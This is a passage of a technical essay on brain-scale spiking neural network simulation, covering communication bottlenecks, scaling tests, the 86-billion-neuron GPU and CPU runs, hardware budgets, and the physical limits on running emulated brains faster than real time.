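The microcircuit model behind these comparisons has 77,000 neurons. A human brain has about a million times as many, roughly 86 billion, connected by at least 100 trillion synapses. No single computer can hold a network that large, so it must be spread over thousands of computers. Two teams in China have now run networks with 86 billion neurons, one on GPUs and one on CPUs. The largest brain models with published results on neuromorphic chips appear to have fewer than 200,000 neurons.

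### Small messages and large tables

Threads on the same node can read each other's spikes from shared memory, but spikes sent between nodes travel in messages, and networks handle large messages much more efficiently than small ones. *CerebroSim*, which describes the CPU run, gives figures for 86 billion neurons spread over 294,912 processes. Each process sends spikes to 19,000 others on average, and the average message contains 357 bytes. A link needs messages of 4 to 8 kilobytes to approach its full speed, so messages this small would use as little as 4% of its capacity.

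The traffic is also uneven, because some brain regions are more active and more densely connected than others. The largest message is about 150 times the size of the average one. Processes that handle busy regions take longer, and the others have to wait for them.

Another problem is the memory taken up by lookup tables, which each process uses to check whether an arriving spike has targets among its own neurons. Older versions of NEST sent every spike to every process, and each process kept one bit for every neuron in the network to make this check. Neuroscience News' *Researchers Find Algorithm for Large Scale Brain Simulations* reports that in a network of a billion neurons, these bits alone fill much of a node's memory. For 86 billion neurons, each process would need 10.75 gigabytes. On 294,912 processes, the tables would take up 3.2 petabytes, more than four times the memory needed for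 100 trillion synapses at 7 bytes each.

Nearly all of these bits would be zero, because a neuron with 10,000 targets reaches only 3.4% of the processes even if every target is on a different one. Jordan, Ippen and colleagues (2018), in *Extremely Scalable Spiking Neuronal Network Simulation Code*, changed NEST to send spikes only to processes that have targets for them. Even before this change, the best software could simulate networks of up to 10% of the human cortex on the largest computers of the time. CerebroSim likewise keeps table entries only for senders that have local targets, which reduced its total memory use by 35% in a test on 144 nodes.

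### Strong and weak scaling

Researchers describe how well a program uses additional nodes in two ways. In a strong-scaling test, the network stays the same while the number of nodes grows, so the run should get faster. In a weak-scaling test, the network grows along with the machine, so the run time should stay the same. If a run takes time T₁ on N₁ nodes and T₂ on N₂ nodes, the efficiencies are

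strong: E = (T₁ × N₁) / (T₂ × N₂)

weak: E = T₁ / T₂.

For example, a network that takes 100 seconds on 10 nodes should take 25 seconds on 40. If it takes 50 seconds, the strong-scaling efficiency is 50%. If a network four times as large takes 125 seconds on the 40 nodes, the weak-scaling efficiency is 80%.

Weak scaling tests whether a larger machine can run a larger brain, and strong scaling whether it can run the same brain faster. The efficiency percentages reported for these tests do not measure actual speed. A program that is slow on few nodes can score well because communication takes up only a small share of its time.

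### Waiting for the slowest node

Lober, Diesmann and Kunkel (2026), in *Exploiting network topology in brain-scale simulations of spiking neural networks*, measured how long NEST's messages take to travel over the network links and found that this accounts for only a small part of the communication time. The rest is mostly waiting, because no node can continue until the slowest one has finished.

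Suppose a node takes 1.6 milliseconds on average to complete a step, with random variations that have a standard deviation of 0.09 milliseconds. The slowest of 128 nodes will typically finish about 2.6 standard deviations, or 0.23 milliseconds, later than average. If the nodes exchange spikes after every step, the waiting adds up to 2.3 milliseconds over ten steps. If they exchange spikes only after the tenth step, the variations partly cancel out. The standard deviation of the total is then √10 × 0.09, or 0.28 milliseconds, and the wait is 0.74 milliseconds. In general, exchanging spikes every D steps instead of every step should reduce the waiting time by a factor of √D.

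The brain's anatomy makes these less frequent exchanges possible. Spikes between neighbouring neurons can arrive within 0.1 ms, but spikes between distant areas of cortex take several milliseconds. So Lober and colleagues put each area on its own node instead of scattering its neurons over all the nodes, as NEST normally does. The short delays then occur only within nodes. With a minimum delay of 1 ms between areas, the nodes need to exchange spikes only once every ten steps.

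On 128 nodes with 130,000 neurons each, this reduced the real-time factor from 22.7 to 15.7. Weak-scaling efficiency, starting from 16 nodes, rose from 41% to 54%. Waiting time fell by 48%, less than the 68% the formula predicts, because a slow node often stayed slow for thousands of steps, so its delays did not cancel out. Spike delivery also took 25% less time because more of each neuron's targets were on the same node and next to one another in memory.

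That test used areas of equal size and activity. In the macaque model of 32 visual areas, the busiest area produced 68% more spikes than the average area. On a supercomputer with 48 threads per node, the node simulating this area took 24% longer per step than the average node, and the new method was no faster than the old one. On a newer machine with 128 threads per node, that node took only 7% longer, and Lober and colleagues report a speedup of 42%. Matching the computer to the brain's layout therefore works best when each node has spare computing power.

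### Running ahead and correcting mistakes

Processes can also continue without waiting and correct errors afterwards. Feng, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *OACM*, let them run for 20 steps between full synchronisations. Suppose a process has reached step 57 when a spike arrives that should have affected a neuron at step 54. The program restores the neuron's saved state from step 53, adds the missing input and recalculates the steps since then. If the neuron had wrongly sent a spike, the process sends an "anti-spike" that subtracts the weight the spike added to each target.

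Feng and colleagues also arranged the processes in a virtual grid. Each process sends messages only to the others in its row or column, which forward spikes to the rest. With 696 processes, each contacts about 51 others instead of 695. neuroAIx connects its FPGA boards in the same pattern with physical cables.

The program simulated a model of the marmoset cortex with 116 areas, 9.7 million neurons and 37 billion synapses. On 174 nodes, it took 13 seconds to simulate 1.5 seconds of activity, which is 8.7 times slower than real time. It was up to 1.4 times faster than CORTEX, the program it builds on. Tripling the number of nodes made it only 1.38 times faster, a strong-scaling efficiency of 46%.

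Feng and colleagues also report that their program was 22.6 times faster than NEST when both ran on 174 nodes. NEST was at its slowest there, taking 295 seconds compared with 72 on 58 nodes, so a NEST user would choose 58 nodes. The factor falls to 5.5 when each program's best time is used.

### The Digital Brain on 14,012 GPUs

A group at Fudan University in Shanghai did the GPU run. *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (Lu, Du and colleagues, 2022) describes a model with 86 billion neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses, which ran on 3,503 nodes with four GPUs each. The journal version appeared in December 2024.

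The model is based on brain scans of one of the researchers. The group divided the brain into about 24,000 small volumes (voxels) and assigned neurons to each in proportion to its grey matter. A diffusion scan, which tracks how water moves along nerve fibres, provided the probability of a connection between each pair of voxels. The program then drew individual synapses at random. Neurons outside the cerebellum receive 1,000 inputs on average, and the 69 billion neurons in the cerebellum receive 100. These averages add up to 23.9 trillion synapses, exactly half the reported total, and the reason for the difference is unclear.

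To reduce traffic, an algorithm placed neurons that communicate a lot on the same GPU. It also divided the GPUs into groups. GPUs in the same group sent spikes directly to one another, while spikes for another group went through a bridge GPU. This reduced the number of separate messages to roughly the square root of the original number.

| Average firing rate (spikes per neuron per second) | Real-time factor |
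|---|---|
| 7 | 65 |
| 15 | 78.8 |
| 30 | 118.8 |

Quadrupling the number of spikes less than doubled the run time, which means that much of the time went to work that doesn't depend on spikes. At the lowest firing rate, each GPU processed about 370 million synaptic events per second, while a single RTX 4090 running the microcircuit model processes about 3.6 billion. Part of this tenfold difference comes from the older GPUs, but communication and uneven workloads probably account for much of it.

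Simplifications also made the simulation faster. *Digital Twin Brain* (2023), another description of the project, gives a time step of 1 ms for the full-size run, ten times as long as the microcircuit model's. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that the model has no synaptic delays or plasticity, and that real neurons can have up to 10,000 inputs. In their commentary on the work, *On the path toward brain-scale simulations*, Wang and Aimone (2024) estimate that the model included about a tenth of the brain's synapses. They note that the simulation also used about a tenth of the computing power of an exascale machine (one that performs 10¹⁸ operations per second), so they consider today's largest supercomputers roughly powerful enough to model every synapse.

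Lu and colleagues compared the model with functional MRI, which measures changes in blood oxygen that follow neural activity. For the resting brain, the simulated and measured signals had an average correlation of 0.93. This is weak evidence that the model works like a brain, because the group had adjusted the synapse strengths to reproduce those same signals. They made the adjustments in a version with only 200 million neurons and 100 synapses per neuron. Larger versions gave very similar signals, so the match doesn't show what the other 85.8 billion neurons contribute.

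A visual task provided a more independent test. The group fitted the input to one visual area, and the model calculated the rest. The correlation averaged 0.53 over the brain, but only 0.37 in the regions beneath the cortex. The simulated activity also predicted how pleasant the person found each of 30 pictures, with a correlation of 0.58, which is better than chance but comes from a single person.

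### CerebroSim on 18,432 nodes

In September 2026, a group at Sun Yat-sen University reported simulating 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses on 18,432 nodes of LineShine, a Chinese supercomputer with 608 CPU cores per node and no GPUs. The model uses leaky integrate-and-fire neurons, and its wiring again comes from MRI and diffusion scans. Unlike the Digital Brain, it includes synaptic delays.

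CerebroSim uses these delays to hide the time messages take. The average delay is 76 steps, so most spikes have plenty of time to arrive. At each step, CerebroSim first sends the spikes due immediately, then uses any remaining network capacity to send spikes due later while the cores continue computing. Messages travel through a virtual grid like the one in OACM, and each process on the way combines small messages going in the same direction.

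Three-dimensional grids generally worked best in the group's tests. For the full run, such a grid would have about 67 processes along each side, so each process would contact about 200 others directly instead of 19,000. The method made the whole program run 1.6 to 3.6 times as fast as it did with standard communication routines.

| Test | Nodes | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Weak scaling, simulation only | 144 to 18,432 | 91% |
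| Weak scaling, including start and finish | 144 to 18,432 | 77% |
| Strong scaling, quarter brain | 576 to 9,216 | 90% |
| Strong scaling, half brain | 2,304 to 9,216 | 93% |
| Strong scaling, half brain | 2,304 to 18,432 | 71% |
| Strong scaling, whole brain | 4,608 to 18,432 | 94% |

In the strong-scaling tests, efficiency fell to 71% when half a brain ran on the full machine, because each node had too little computation to cover the time spent on communication. A whole brain would probably reach the same limit on a machine twice as large.

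In the weak-scaling runs, computation took between 2,867 and 2,930 seconds, or about 48 minutes. The paper doesn't state how much model time this covered or how long a time step was, so the real-time factor is unknown. A run would have been about 290 times slower than real time if it covered ten seconds of activity, or about 29 times slower if it covered 100 seconds. Its speed therefore can't be compared with the Digital Brain's.

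The group reports a sustained rate of 24.44 petaflops, or about 24 million billion arithmetic operations per second. This is only 1.1% of the theoretical peak of the nodes it used, which suggests that the cores spent most of their time on memory access and other non-arithmetic work. Scaling efficiency can still be high because it only compares performance per node on thousands of nodes with performance per node on 144.

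### What the human-scale runs leave open

Both runs simulate about as many neurons as a human brain has, but neither reproduces its wiring. Diffusion scans show bundles of fibres rather than single connections, and they don't show which way signals travel. If the program generated two networks from the same scan, they would have different synapses. Neither model therefore meets Zanichelli and colleagues' definition of a brain emulation, which requires an accurate map of the synapses.

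The synapses in both models are also static, so neither network can learn. The CerebroSim group left plasticity out because there is too little biological evidence to set its parameters across a whole brain. They checked their model's activity using spike patterns from 5,638 neurons, simulated under normal and epileptic conditions. They acknowledge a mismatch between spiking simulations and functional MRI. Wang and Aimone expect that, with learning and dendrites added, the neurons could eventually take more computing resources to simulate than the synapses.

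Fixed random wiring also allows procedural connectivity, which saves memory by regenerating synapses instead of storing them. CerebroSim can do either, and regeneration reduced memory use to 22% of the original in the test on 144 nodes. It is unclear which method the full run used. The smallest machine that could run the whole brain, with 4,608 nodes, has 2.7 petabytes of memory, enough for either method. Golosio and colleagues write that the Digital Brain doesn't store information about individual synapses. Its GPUs had 224 terabytes of memory, or 4.7 bytes for each reported synapse, which leaves little room for anything beyond the target's identity.

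### Building large networks on GPUs

In 2025, Golosio and colleagues ran a random network with 230 million neurons and 2.59 trillion synapses on 1,024 A100 GPUs, storing every synapse. Their main contribution is a faster way to build such networks.

Building the network is difficult because each connection between two processes requires information on both. The receiving process stores the synapse, and the sending process needs a record of where to send its spikes. In an earlier version, the processes exchanged this information in messages. Now both start the same random-number generator from the same seed, so the sending process can work out, without messages, which of its neurons the receiving process has connected. On 32 GPUs, building the macaque model took 56 seconds instead of 686.

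To estimate the requirements of larger machines, they had four GPUs build only their share of a much larger network. By this estimate, all 3,456 nodes of Italy's Leonardo supercomputer could hold a network of 35 trillion synapses and build it in about a minute and a half. At that size, the lookup tables have to move to CPU memory, which slows the simulation.

They also expect that JUPITER, a newer supercomputer in Germany, could hold 20 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, about as many as they attribute to the human cortex. Futurism's *Computer Brain* reports that the team has demonstrated a network of this size on JUPITER. The 2025 paper only projects this, and the largest network it describes running is almost 40 times smaller.

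Simulating a brain from its measured wiring would require different software for building the network. A random network can be generated from a short rule for each group of neurons, but a measured wiring map has to be loaded from files. At 7 bytes per synapse, a map of 100 trillion synapses would fill 700 terabytes. Golosio and colleagues list efficient loading of complete wiring maps as future work.

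### A hardware budget for 100 trillion stored synapses

The table estimates how many machines of several types would be needed to store a human brain's synapses, by dividing 100 trillion synapses by the number that fit on each machine. Power is the maximum or assumed figure for each machine, with 400 watts assumed for a GPU.

| Machine | Basis for capacity | Synapses per machine | Machines needed | Power |
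|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPU with 64 gigabytes | 7 bytes per synapse | 9.1 billion | 11,000 | 4.4 MW |
| GPU with 64 gigabytes | run by Golosio and colleagues | 2.53 billion | 40,000 | 16 MW |
| Hala Point | Intel's stated maximum | 128 billion | 780 | 2 MW |
| Hala Point | fly model on Loihi 2 | 1.4 billion | 70,000 | 180 MW |
| Graphcore Bow IPU | microcircuit model | 75 million | 1.3 million | 97 MW (chips only) |
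| BrainScaleS-1 wafer | all synapse circuits | 44 million | 2.3 million | 4.5 GW |

Hala Point appears to need the least power, though this comparison relies on Intel's stated maximum power draw. It looks even better when judged by neuron count, since 75 machines would provide the 86 billion neurons of a human brain, but they would have less than a tenth of its synapses.

Even 780 machines is an optimistic estimate, because Intel's maximum synapse count leaves only about 1.1 bits of memory per synapse. At one byte per synapse, the simulation would need more than 5,000 Hala Points. If 64-gigabyte GPUs could store synapses at 1.1 bits each, about 215 of them would be enough.

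Systems that keep synapses on the chip instead of in external memory become extremely large when the main requirement is storage. The on-chip memory of IPUs and Loihi 2 takes up far more chip area per byte than DRAM, and BrainScaleS needs a separate circuit for every synapse. These designs are practical for small networks that must run quickly.

SpiNNaker2, a neuromorphic design, avoids this problem because each chip can have up to 8 gigabytes of external memory. Storing 100 trillion synapses at 7 bytes each would take 87,500 chips, two and a half times as many as the Dresden machine has. However, 86 billion neurons would need about 570,000 chips at the stated capacity of 150,000 neurons each. The software also can't yet keep synapses in external memory.

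The number of synapses is also uncertain. Wang and Aimone put it at about a quadrillion, which would multiply every count in the table by ten. Learning would require still more memory if each synapse had to store a record of its recent activity as well as its weight.

These figures cover only storage capacity, not the links between machines. In tests by Schöfmann and colleagues, the microcircuit model already ran more slowly on eight IPUs than on four, and BrainScaleS-1 lost spikes on the links to a single wafer. Connecting a million such devices would take far more cables, switches and power than the table includes. The human-scale runs on GPUs and CPUs show that existing networks can carry the spikes of 86 billion neurons, although the only run with a known speed was at least 65 times slower than real time.

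## How much faster than real time a brain could run

The fastest human-brain-scale simulation whose speed is known ran 65 times slower than real time. The record for the microcircuit model is 22.7 times faster than real time. Schöfmann and colleagues write that modellers hope to reach 100 times real time, and books about brain emulation discuss speeds of a thousand, ten thousand or even a million times real time. Signalling delays, power and heat determine how close a machine could come to these speeds. Below, S is speed relative to the brain, which is one divided by the real-time factor.

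### The time left for each step

A machine running at S times real time has 0.1 ms ÷ S to finish a 0.1 ms step, including the exchange of spikes. The table also shows how far a signal can travel in that time at half the speed of light. *Scales*, a chapter of the economist Robin Hanson's book on brain emulations, gives that speed as typical for signals on circuit boards.

| S | Time per step | Distance a signal can travel |
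|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 µs | 15 km |
| 100 | 1 µs | 150 m |
| 1,000 | 0.1 µs | 15 m |
| 10,000 | 10 ns | 1.5 m |
| 1 million | 0.1 ns | 1.5 cm |

Every step on neuroAIx requires two hops of 0.8 microseconds each, which would limit the machine to 62 times real time even if its boards computed instantly.

Almost all of this delay arises in the electronics at each end of the cable, since a signal crosses two metres in about 13 nanoseconds. *neuroAIx-Framework* describes how the boards encode each packet, check it for errors and resend it if necessary. Better electronics could therefore greatly reduce the delay. The router that Heinemann and Schemmel simulated for BrainScaleS-2 passes on a spike in 16 nanoseconds, and one such hop per step would allow speeds of up to 6,250 times real time.

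Analog circuits have no time steps, which helps BrainScaleS-1 run a reduced network at 10,000 times real time, but their spikes still have to arrive on time.

### Matching the machine's delays to the brain's

A spike doesn't have to arrive within one step if the biological connection is slow. It only has to arrive before it is due, so

S ≤ biological delay ÷ signalling delay in the machine.

A spike can reach a neighbouring neuron in as little as 0.1 ms, but it takes much longer to travel between the brain's two hemispheres. *Scales* gives the speed of signals in nerve fibres as 0.5 to 120 metres per second, and at 10 metres per second a 10-centimetre path takes 10 ms. The next table compares the two cases, assuming a message within a chip takes 10 nanoseconds.

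| Route in the machine | Signalling delay | Highest S for a 0.1 ms connection | Highest S for a 10 ms connection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within one chip | 10 ns | 10,000 | 1 million |
| One hop between boards | 0.8 µs | 125 | 12,500 |
| 100 hops | 80 µs | 1.25 | 125 |

Neighbouring neurons should therefore share a chip wherever possible, while the two hemispheres can be on different boards. But cortex is a continuous sheet, and one square millimetre of it takes up four IPUs, so many short connections have to cross between chips however the neurons are arranged.

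A modeller could lengthen the delays of those connections, but this would change the model. Zenke and Gerstner (2014), in *Limits to high-speed simulations of spiking neural networks using general-purpose computers*, found that a network of 4,000 neurons behaved much the same with delays of 20 ms as with 0.8 ms. They questioned whether such long delays are plausible. The behaviour of a larger or more structured network might also change more.

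Long routes between boards can also limit a machine's speed. *neuroAIx-Framework* summarises earlier work by the Aachen group, which found that grids linking each board only to its neighbours were too slow for connections through white matter. The group proposed adding links that skip over many boards. If these reduced a route from 100 hops to 10, the speed limit for a connection with a 10 ms delay would rise from 125 to 1,250 times real time.

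Spike traffic grows with speed too. At 1,000 times real time, 86 billion neurons that each fire once per second of model time would produce 86 trillion spikes per second of wall-clock time. At 4 bytes per spike, that is 344 terabytes per second, even if each spike went to only one place. Using more processors adds to the traffic because each one simulates a smaller piece of tissue, which has more surface relative to its volume, so a larger share of its connections lead outside.

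### Why adding processors stops helping

Zenke and Gerstner describe the run time on n cores with a formula that, without a nearly constant term for the volume of data, is

T = α/n + β log₂ n.

Here α is the computing time on one core and β is the time for one round of communication. The number of rounds grows with n because the cores share their spikes in stages, and after each stage a core has the spikes from twice as many cores as before.

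Suppose a 0.1 ms step takes 1,000 microseconds on one core, and each round takes 1 microsecond.

| Cores | Computing (µs) | Communication (µs) | Total (µs) | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 | 0.1 |
| 64 | 15.6 | 6 | 21.6 | 4.6 |
| 512 | 2.0 | 9 | 11.0 | 9.1 |
| 4,096 | 0.2 | 12 | 12.2 | 8.2 |

Going from 512 cores to 4,096 saves less than 2 microseconds of computing but adds 3 microseconds of communication, so the simulation slows down. Schöfmann and colleagues' simulation slowed down for the same reason when they used eight IPUs instead of four.

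Zenke and Gerstner measured this limit on four computers connected by Ethernet. A network of 25,000 neurons with fixed weights couldn't run faster than about five times real time. *Real-time cortical simulations* (2018) reports that a network of 20,480 neurons stopped getting faster beyond 32 processes. Networks 16 and 64 times as large could use more processes, but that doesn't make a brain of fixed size run faster. Senk and colleagues note that CPU programs now spend longer communicating between computers than neuroAIx needs for the entire microcircuit simulation.

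Zenke and Gerstner concluded that running simulations much faster than real time requires special hardware with short communication delays. The IPUs are evidence that short delays matter, but they were designed for AI, so the hardware doesn't have to be built specifically for brain simulation.

*How Amdahl's Law limits the performance of large artificial neural networks* concludes, more pessimistically, that processor-based simulators with present technology "surely cannot simulate the whole brain", least of all in real time. Amdahl's law states that if a fraction f of a job cannot run in parallel, no number of processors can speed it up by more than a factor of 1/f. Since the paper was published, CPUs and GPUs have run networks with 86 billion neurons, but none of these networks could learn, which the paper counts as part of simulating a brain. The word "surely" is still too strong. Amdahl's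 law sets no permanent limit, because engineers can reduce f by using faster links or exchanging spikes less often.

### Power grows in proportion to speed

If the energy per synaptic event stays constant, then

power = energy per event × events per second of model time × S.

A human brain has about 100 trillion synaptic events per second. At the IPUs' 13 nanojoules per event, simulating it in real time would take 1.3 megawatts. Running it 1,000 times faster would take 1.3 gigawatts, about the output of a large nuclear reactor. Running it a million times faster than real time would take 1.3 terawatts, roughly a third of the world's average electricity consumption. These figures cover only the chips and assume that a machine much larger and faster than any tested would be equally efficient.

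The energy needed to simulate a given period doesn't depend on the speedup S in principle. A simulated year takes about 11 gigawatt-hours, whether the machine draws 1.3 megawatts for a year or 1.3 gigawatts for just under nine hours. On real hardware, a faster run reduces the energy used by idle parts because they draw power for less time, but raising a chip's clock speed usually requires a higher voltage and therefore more energy per operation.

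Power estimates also go out of date quickly. *Real-time million-synapse simulation of rat barrel cortex* cites an estimate that simulating the human cortex in real time on supercomputers like IBM's Blue Gene/P would take about 10 gigawatts, and calls such a simulation impossible for that reason. The IPU-based estimate for the whole brain is almost 8,000 times lower, although the two estimates use different models and methods.

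### Getting the heat out

A faster machine draws more power but has to be smaller so that its signals arrive in time. If the speedup S doubles, the power doubles, while the maximum width halves and the maximum volume falls to an eighth. The heat per unit of volume therefore rises at least as fast as S⁴.

At 1,000 times real time, a signal simulating a connection with a 10 ms delay can travel 1.5 kilometres at half the speed of light. A site that wide could dissipate 1.3 gigawatts of heat. At a million times real time, the machine could be at most 1.5 metres wide and would have to dissipate 1.3 terawatts.

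A litre of water absorbs about 420 kilojoules when it warms from freezing to boiling. The slower machine would need about 3 cubic metres of cooling water per second, and the faster one about 3,100. If pipes occupied half the cross-section of the 1.5-metre machine, the water would have to move at 2.8 kilometres per second, almost twice the speed of sound in water. A human brain simulation at a million times real time is therefore not feasible at present energy use. If each event used 0.2 picojoules, as in the brain, the same machine would give off only 20 megawatts, and 48 litres of water per second would cool it.

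### How far devices are from the physical limit

The laws of physics permit much lower energy use than this. Rolf Landauer calculated in 1961 that erasing one bit gives off at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. This minimum, known as Landauer's limit, is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature.

Each synaptic event in the simulation overwrites one 32-bit number in a ring buffer. At Landauer's limit, the minimum energy needed to erase information, this would take about 10⁻¹⁹ joules. The IPUs use 13 nanojoules per event, about 130 billion times the limit, and the brain uses about 2 million times the limit. At the limit, the synaptic events of a human brain running a million times faster than real time would give off about 10 watts of heat.

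Nobody knows how to build such a machine, and the 10 watts exclude the energy needed to carry spikes, update neurons and correct errors. Hardware can in principle go below the limit by computing reversibly, without erasing its intermediate results. Hanson (2016), in *The Age of Em*, expects emulations on reversible hardware to use much less energy than a human brain at the same speed. But reversible circuits lose more energy the faster they switch, so this saving shrinks as S rises.

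A fast machine doesn't have to be efficient to be useful. A comment in the LessWrong discussion *brain efficiency much more than you wanted to know* compares birds, which use calories very efficiently in flight, with planes, which are better when top speed matters.

### What Sandberg, Bostrom and Hanson claim

In 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom expected early emulations to run close to real time, or more slowly if computing power was scarce, and communication between processors to limit their speed. They calculated that the fastest nerve fibres cross the brain in about 1 ms, so to run in real time, processors exchanging signals at the speed of light must be within 300 kilometres of one another. At 1,000 times real time, this distance shrinks to 300 metres.

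The cap on communication has held up better than their estimate of the computing power required. They estimated that a human-scale spiking network would need 10¹⁸ operations per second to run in real time. The nodes that ran CerebroSim have a theoretical peak of more than twice that, but the simulation achieved only 1.1% of that peak.

Bostrom went much further in *Superintelligence* (2014), in a passage quoted in *On the potential of superfast minds* (Milan, 2024). He wrote that an emulation running at 10,000 times real time could read a book in a few seconds and write a PhD thesis in an afternoon, and that at a million times it could do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day. The last figure is about right, since a million eight-hour days come to just over 900 years of continuous thought. His claim that a falling teacup would take several hours to reach the carpet at 10,000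 times real time is an overestimate, because a one-metre fall lasts 0.45 seconds, or 75 minutes to the emulation. Bostrom assumes "fast hardware", so the passage describes what such speeds would mean without showing that they are possible.

*Scales* derives a maximum speed in two ways. Signals travel between one million and 300 million times faster in electronics than in nerve fibres, and this ratio limits the speed-up, S, if the emulation is as small as a brain. Present machines are far larger. A machine spread over 100 metres would take about 0.7 microseconds to send a signal from end to end, so a connection that takes 1 ms in the brain would limit it to 1,500 times real time.

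The other derivation starts from a neuron's reaction time of about 20 ms. The fastest circuits switch in 1.5 picoseconds, so a program that needed 10,000 switching times to compute whether a neuron fires would run about a million times faster than the brain. But a simulation with 0.1 ms steps needs 200 steps to cover 20 ms, which leaves 50 switching times for each step, including the exchange of spikes. The IPUs take 4.4 microseconds per step, or nearly 3 million switching times. Hanson adds the condition that energy and cooling must be cheap enough, which they are not at 13 nanojoules per event.

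*How smart could a superintelligence get?* makes a similar argument. Transistors switch billions of times per second and the fastest neurons fire about a hundred times, so a machine could be 10,000 times faster than a brain even if each spike took a thousand transistor operations. The page presents this as a comparison of clock speeds, not an estimate of the computation needed to simulate a neuron. The IPUs need 810,000 clock cycles per spike instead of a thousand operations, because a neuron firing 100 times per second has 100 simulation steps between spikes and each step takes 8,100 cycles. At 1.85 billion cycles per second, the simulation would run at 23 times real time, in line with the measured speed.

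In *The Age of Em*, Hanson assumes that emulated people, or "ems", typically run at 1,000 times real time. He also assumes that emulations have become cheap to make, perhaps within a century, and that they run on very parallel, specialised hardware. At today's energy per event, each em at this speed would need its own 1.3-gigawatt power station. Spikes between neighbouring neurons would also have to arrive within 0.1 microseconds, several times faster than a hop in neuroAIx. Neither requirement conflicts with physics, so 1,000 times real time is a reasonable assumption about much better hardware. Running at a million times real time would also require energy use close to the brain's, in a machine less than two metres wide.

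### One fast brain or many copies

A thousand copies of a brain running in real time process as many synaptic events per second as one brain running a thousand times faster, but the two place very different demands on the hardware.

| | One brain at 1,000 times real time | 1,000 copies in real time |
|---|---|---|
| Synaptic events per second | 10¹⁷ | 10¹⁷ |
| Power at 13 nJ per event | 1.3 GW | 1.3 GW |
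| Synapse memory at 7 bytes each | 0.7 petabytes | 700 petabytes |
| Wall-clock time per 0.1 ms step | 0.1 µs | 100 µs |

The copies need a thousand times as much memory unless they can share fixed weights, but ordinary networks are fast enough to connect their processors. AI Impacts' *Time flies when robots rule the earth* reports Hanson's argument that doubling an em's speed roughly doubles the cost of computing but hardly changes the cost of memory, so slowing down saves little once memory is the main expense. Hanson expects the total cost to be roughly proportional to speed up to about a million times real time. The table supports this for energy, but the hardware cost can't stay proportional once communication delays prevent extra processors from speeding up the simulation.

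Whether to run one brain faster or run more copies depends on whether the work can be divided. A researcher who wants to test a thousand parameter settings can run a thousand copies. Copies don't help in a study of how one network changes over a simulated year, because each day depends on the one before. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group summary of Bostrom's book, gives the example of one person working ten times faster, who would find a fact on the internet in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching in parallel would be only a bit faster. Groups of people bring varied knowledge, which copies of one brain would lack at first. Hanson expects managers and programmers to run fast, and short-lived copies to do most of the work.

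### A fast brain in a slow world

A brain running at S times real time also needs its input S times faster. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024) estimates that human senses gather about a billion bits per second, while behaviour expresses only about 10. At 1,000 times real time, the senses would need about a terabit per second. High-speed cameras could supply more images, but successive images would be almost identical because the world wouldn't move any faster.

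A simulated environment can keep pace with a sped-up brain. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that a convincing environment needs several hundred trillion operations per second to run in real time, so it would need several hundred quadrillion to run at 1,000 times that speed. This is still less than a thousandth of their estimate for the brain itself.

A sped-up brain would have to wait for anything outside its simulation. At 1,000 times real time, a web page that loads in half a second would take more than eight minutes of subjective time. Even searching for a fact would speed up tenfold only if the internet did too. Distance would also limit conversation. Hanson calculates that brain emulations running at 1,000 times human speed must be within 15 kilometres of each other to meet comfortably in virtual reality. Light takes 0.1 ms to cover that distance and back, which they would experience as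 a tenth of a second.

Long waits for input could harm a simulated brain. Sandberg and Bostrom cite evidence that people deprived of sensory input or movement develop mental deficits within a few days. At 1,000 times real time, three simulated days pass in just over four minutes. Neuroscientists who study learning can avoid the delays by storing the stimuli in advance and playing them back at the simulation's speed, but a simulation that exchanges signals with a living animal has to run at the animal's speed.

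## Choosing between dedicated hardware and AI accelerators

Large networks run best on GPUs and supercomputers, which have enough memory to store them, while small networks run fastest on machines with fast links or on-chip memory. Which kind of machine to invest in depends on what limits brain simulation, and researchers disagree about that. Some blame the design of general-purpose chips, others the small market for specialized ones, and others a lack of data about brains.

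### Arguments for a different kind of chip

Mishra (2026) argues in *The Dimensionality Gap* that simulating a human brain on GPUs runs into three barriers. The brain's wiring runs in three dimensions while a chip is flat, so signals crossing the chip have to share fewer paths. A real neuron reaches all its targets at once through its branching axon, but a processor has to write to them in batches. And a GPU uses about 300 times as much energy per arithmetic operation as the brain uses per synaptic event. The energy gap is far larger when simulating a whole synaptic event, even on the IPUs.

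The barrier to writing is the easiest to check. With 86 billion neurons, 7,000 targets each, one spike per second and 8 bytes per event, Mishra calculates a memory bandwidth of

86 × 10⁹ × 7,000 × 1 × 8 = 4.8 × 10¹⁵ bytes per second.

This is about 1,400 times what an H100, a data-centre GPU, can deliver, but a single GPU couldn't hold the whole network. An H100's 80 gigabytes of memory can hold about 11 billion synapses at 7 bytes each, and simulating them in real time at one spike per second would use less than 3% of its peak bandwidth. Mishra adds that scattered accesses achieve only 1 to 10% of that peak, so memory bandwidth would prevent real-time simulation only towards the lower end of that range.

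Mishra accepts that 10,000 to a million GPUs could run a large brain simulation but calls such a cluster impractical. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues note in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* that the AI company xAI has already assembled 100,000 H100 GPUs. The obstacle is therefore cost rather than feasibility.

Mishra proposes stacking at least ten layers of neuromorphic circuits and connecting them with light. The first version would hold a billion neurons, about 1% of the number in a human brain, and draw at most 500 watts. Mishra calls the design speculative because engineers don't yet know how to make and cool such a stack. Better evidence for dedicated hardware comes from neuroAIx, whose direct links between FPGAs more than made up for an old manufacturing process.

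### The advantage of a mass market

In 2017, IEEE Spectrum's *Neuromorphic Chips Are Destined for Deep Learning—or Obscurity* described neuromorphic researchers trying to enter the AI market. Their competitors already had good software, many trained engineers and a large installed base. Steve Furber, who led SpiNNaker, said neuromorphic systems had few users, required specialised knowledge and had not clearly beaten the alternative in any high-volume application. William Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, said the energy advantage of neuromorphic chips disappeared after accounting for accuracy.

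Dally's point was about deep learning and doesn't apply to brain simulation, where SpiNNaker closely matched the firing statistics of the reference simulator. The economic argument still holds. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation, so a chip designed for them would have very few buyers, while GPU users regularly get new chips that the AI industry has paid for. The IPU record also shows that commercial AI chips can match the best dedicated machine when researchers write software to suit them.

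### Data as the main barrier

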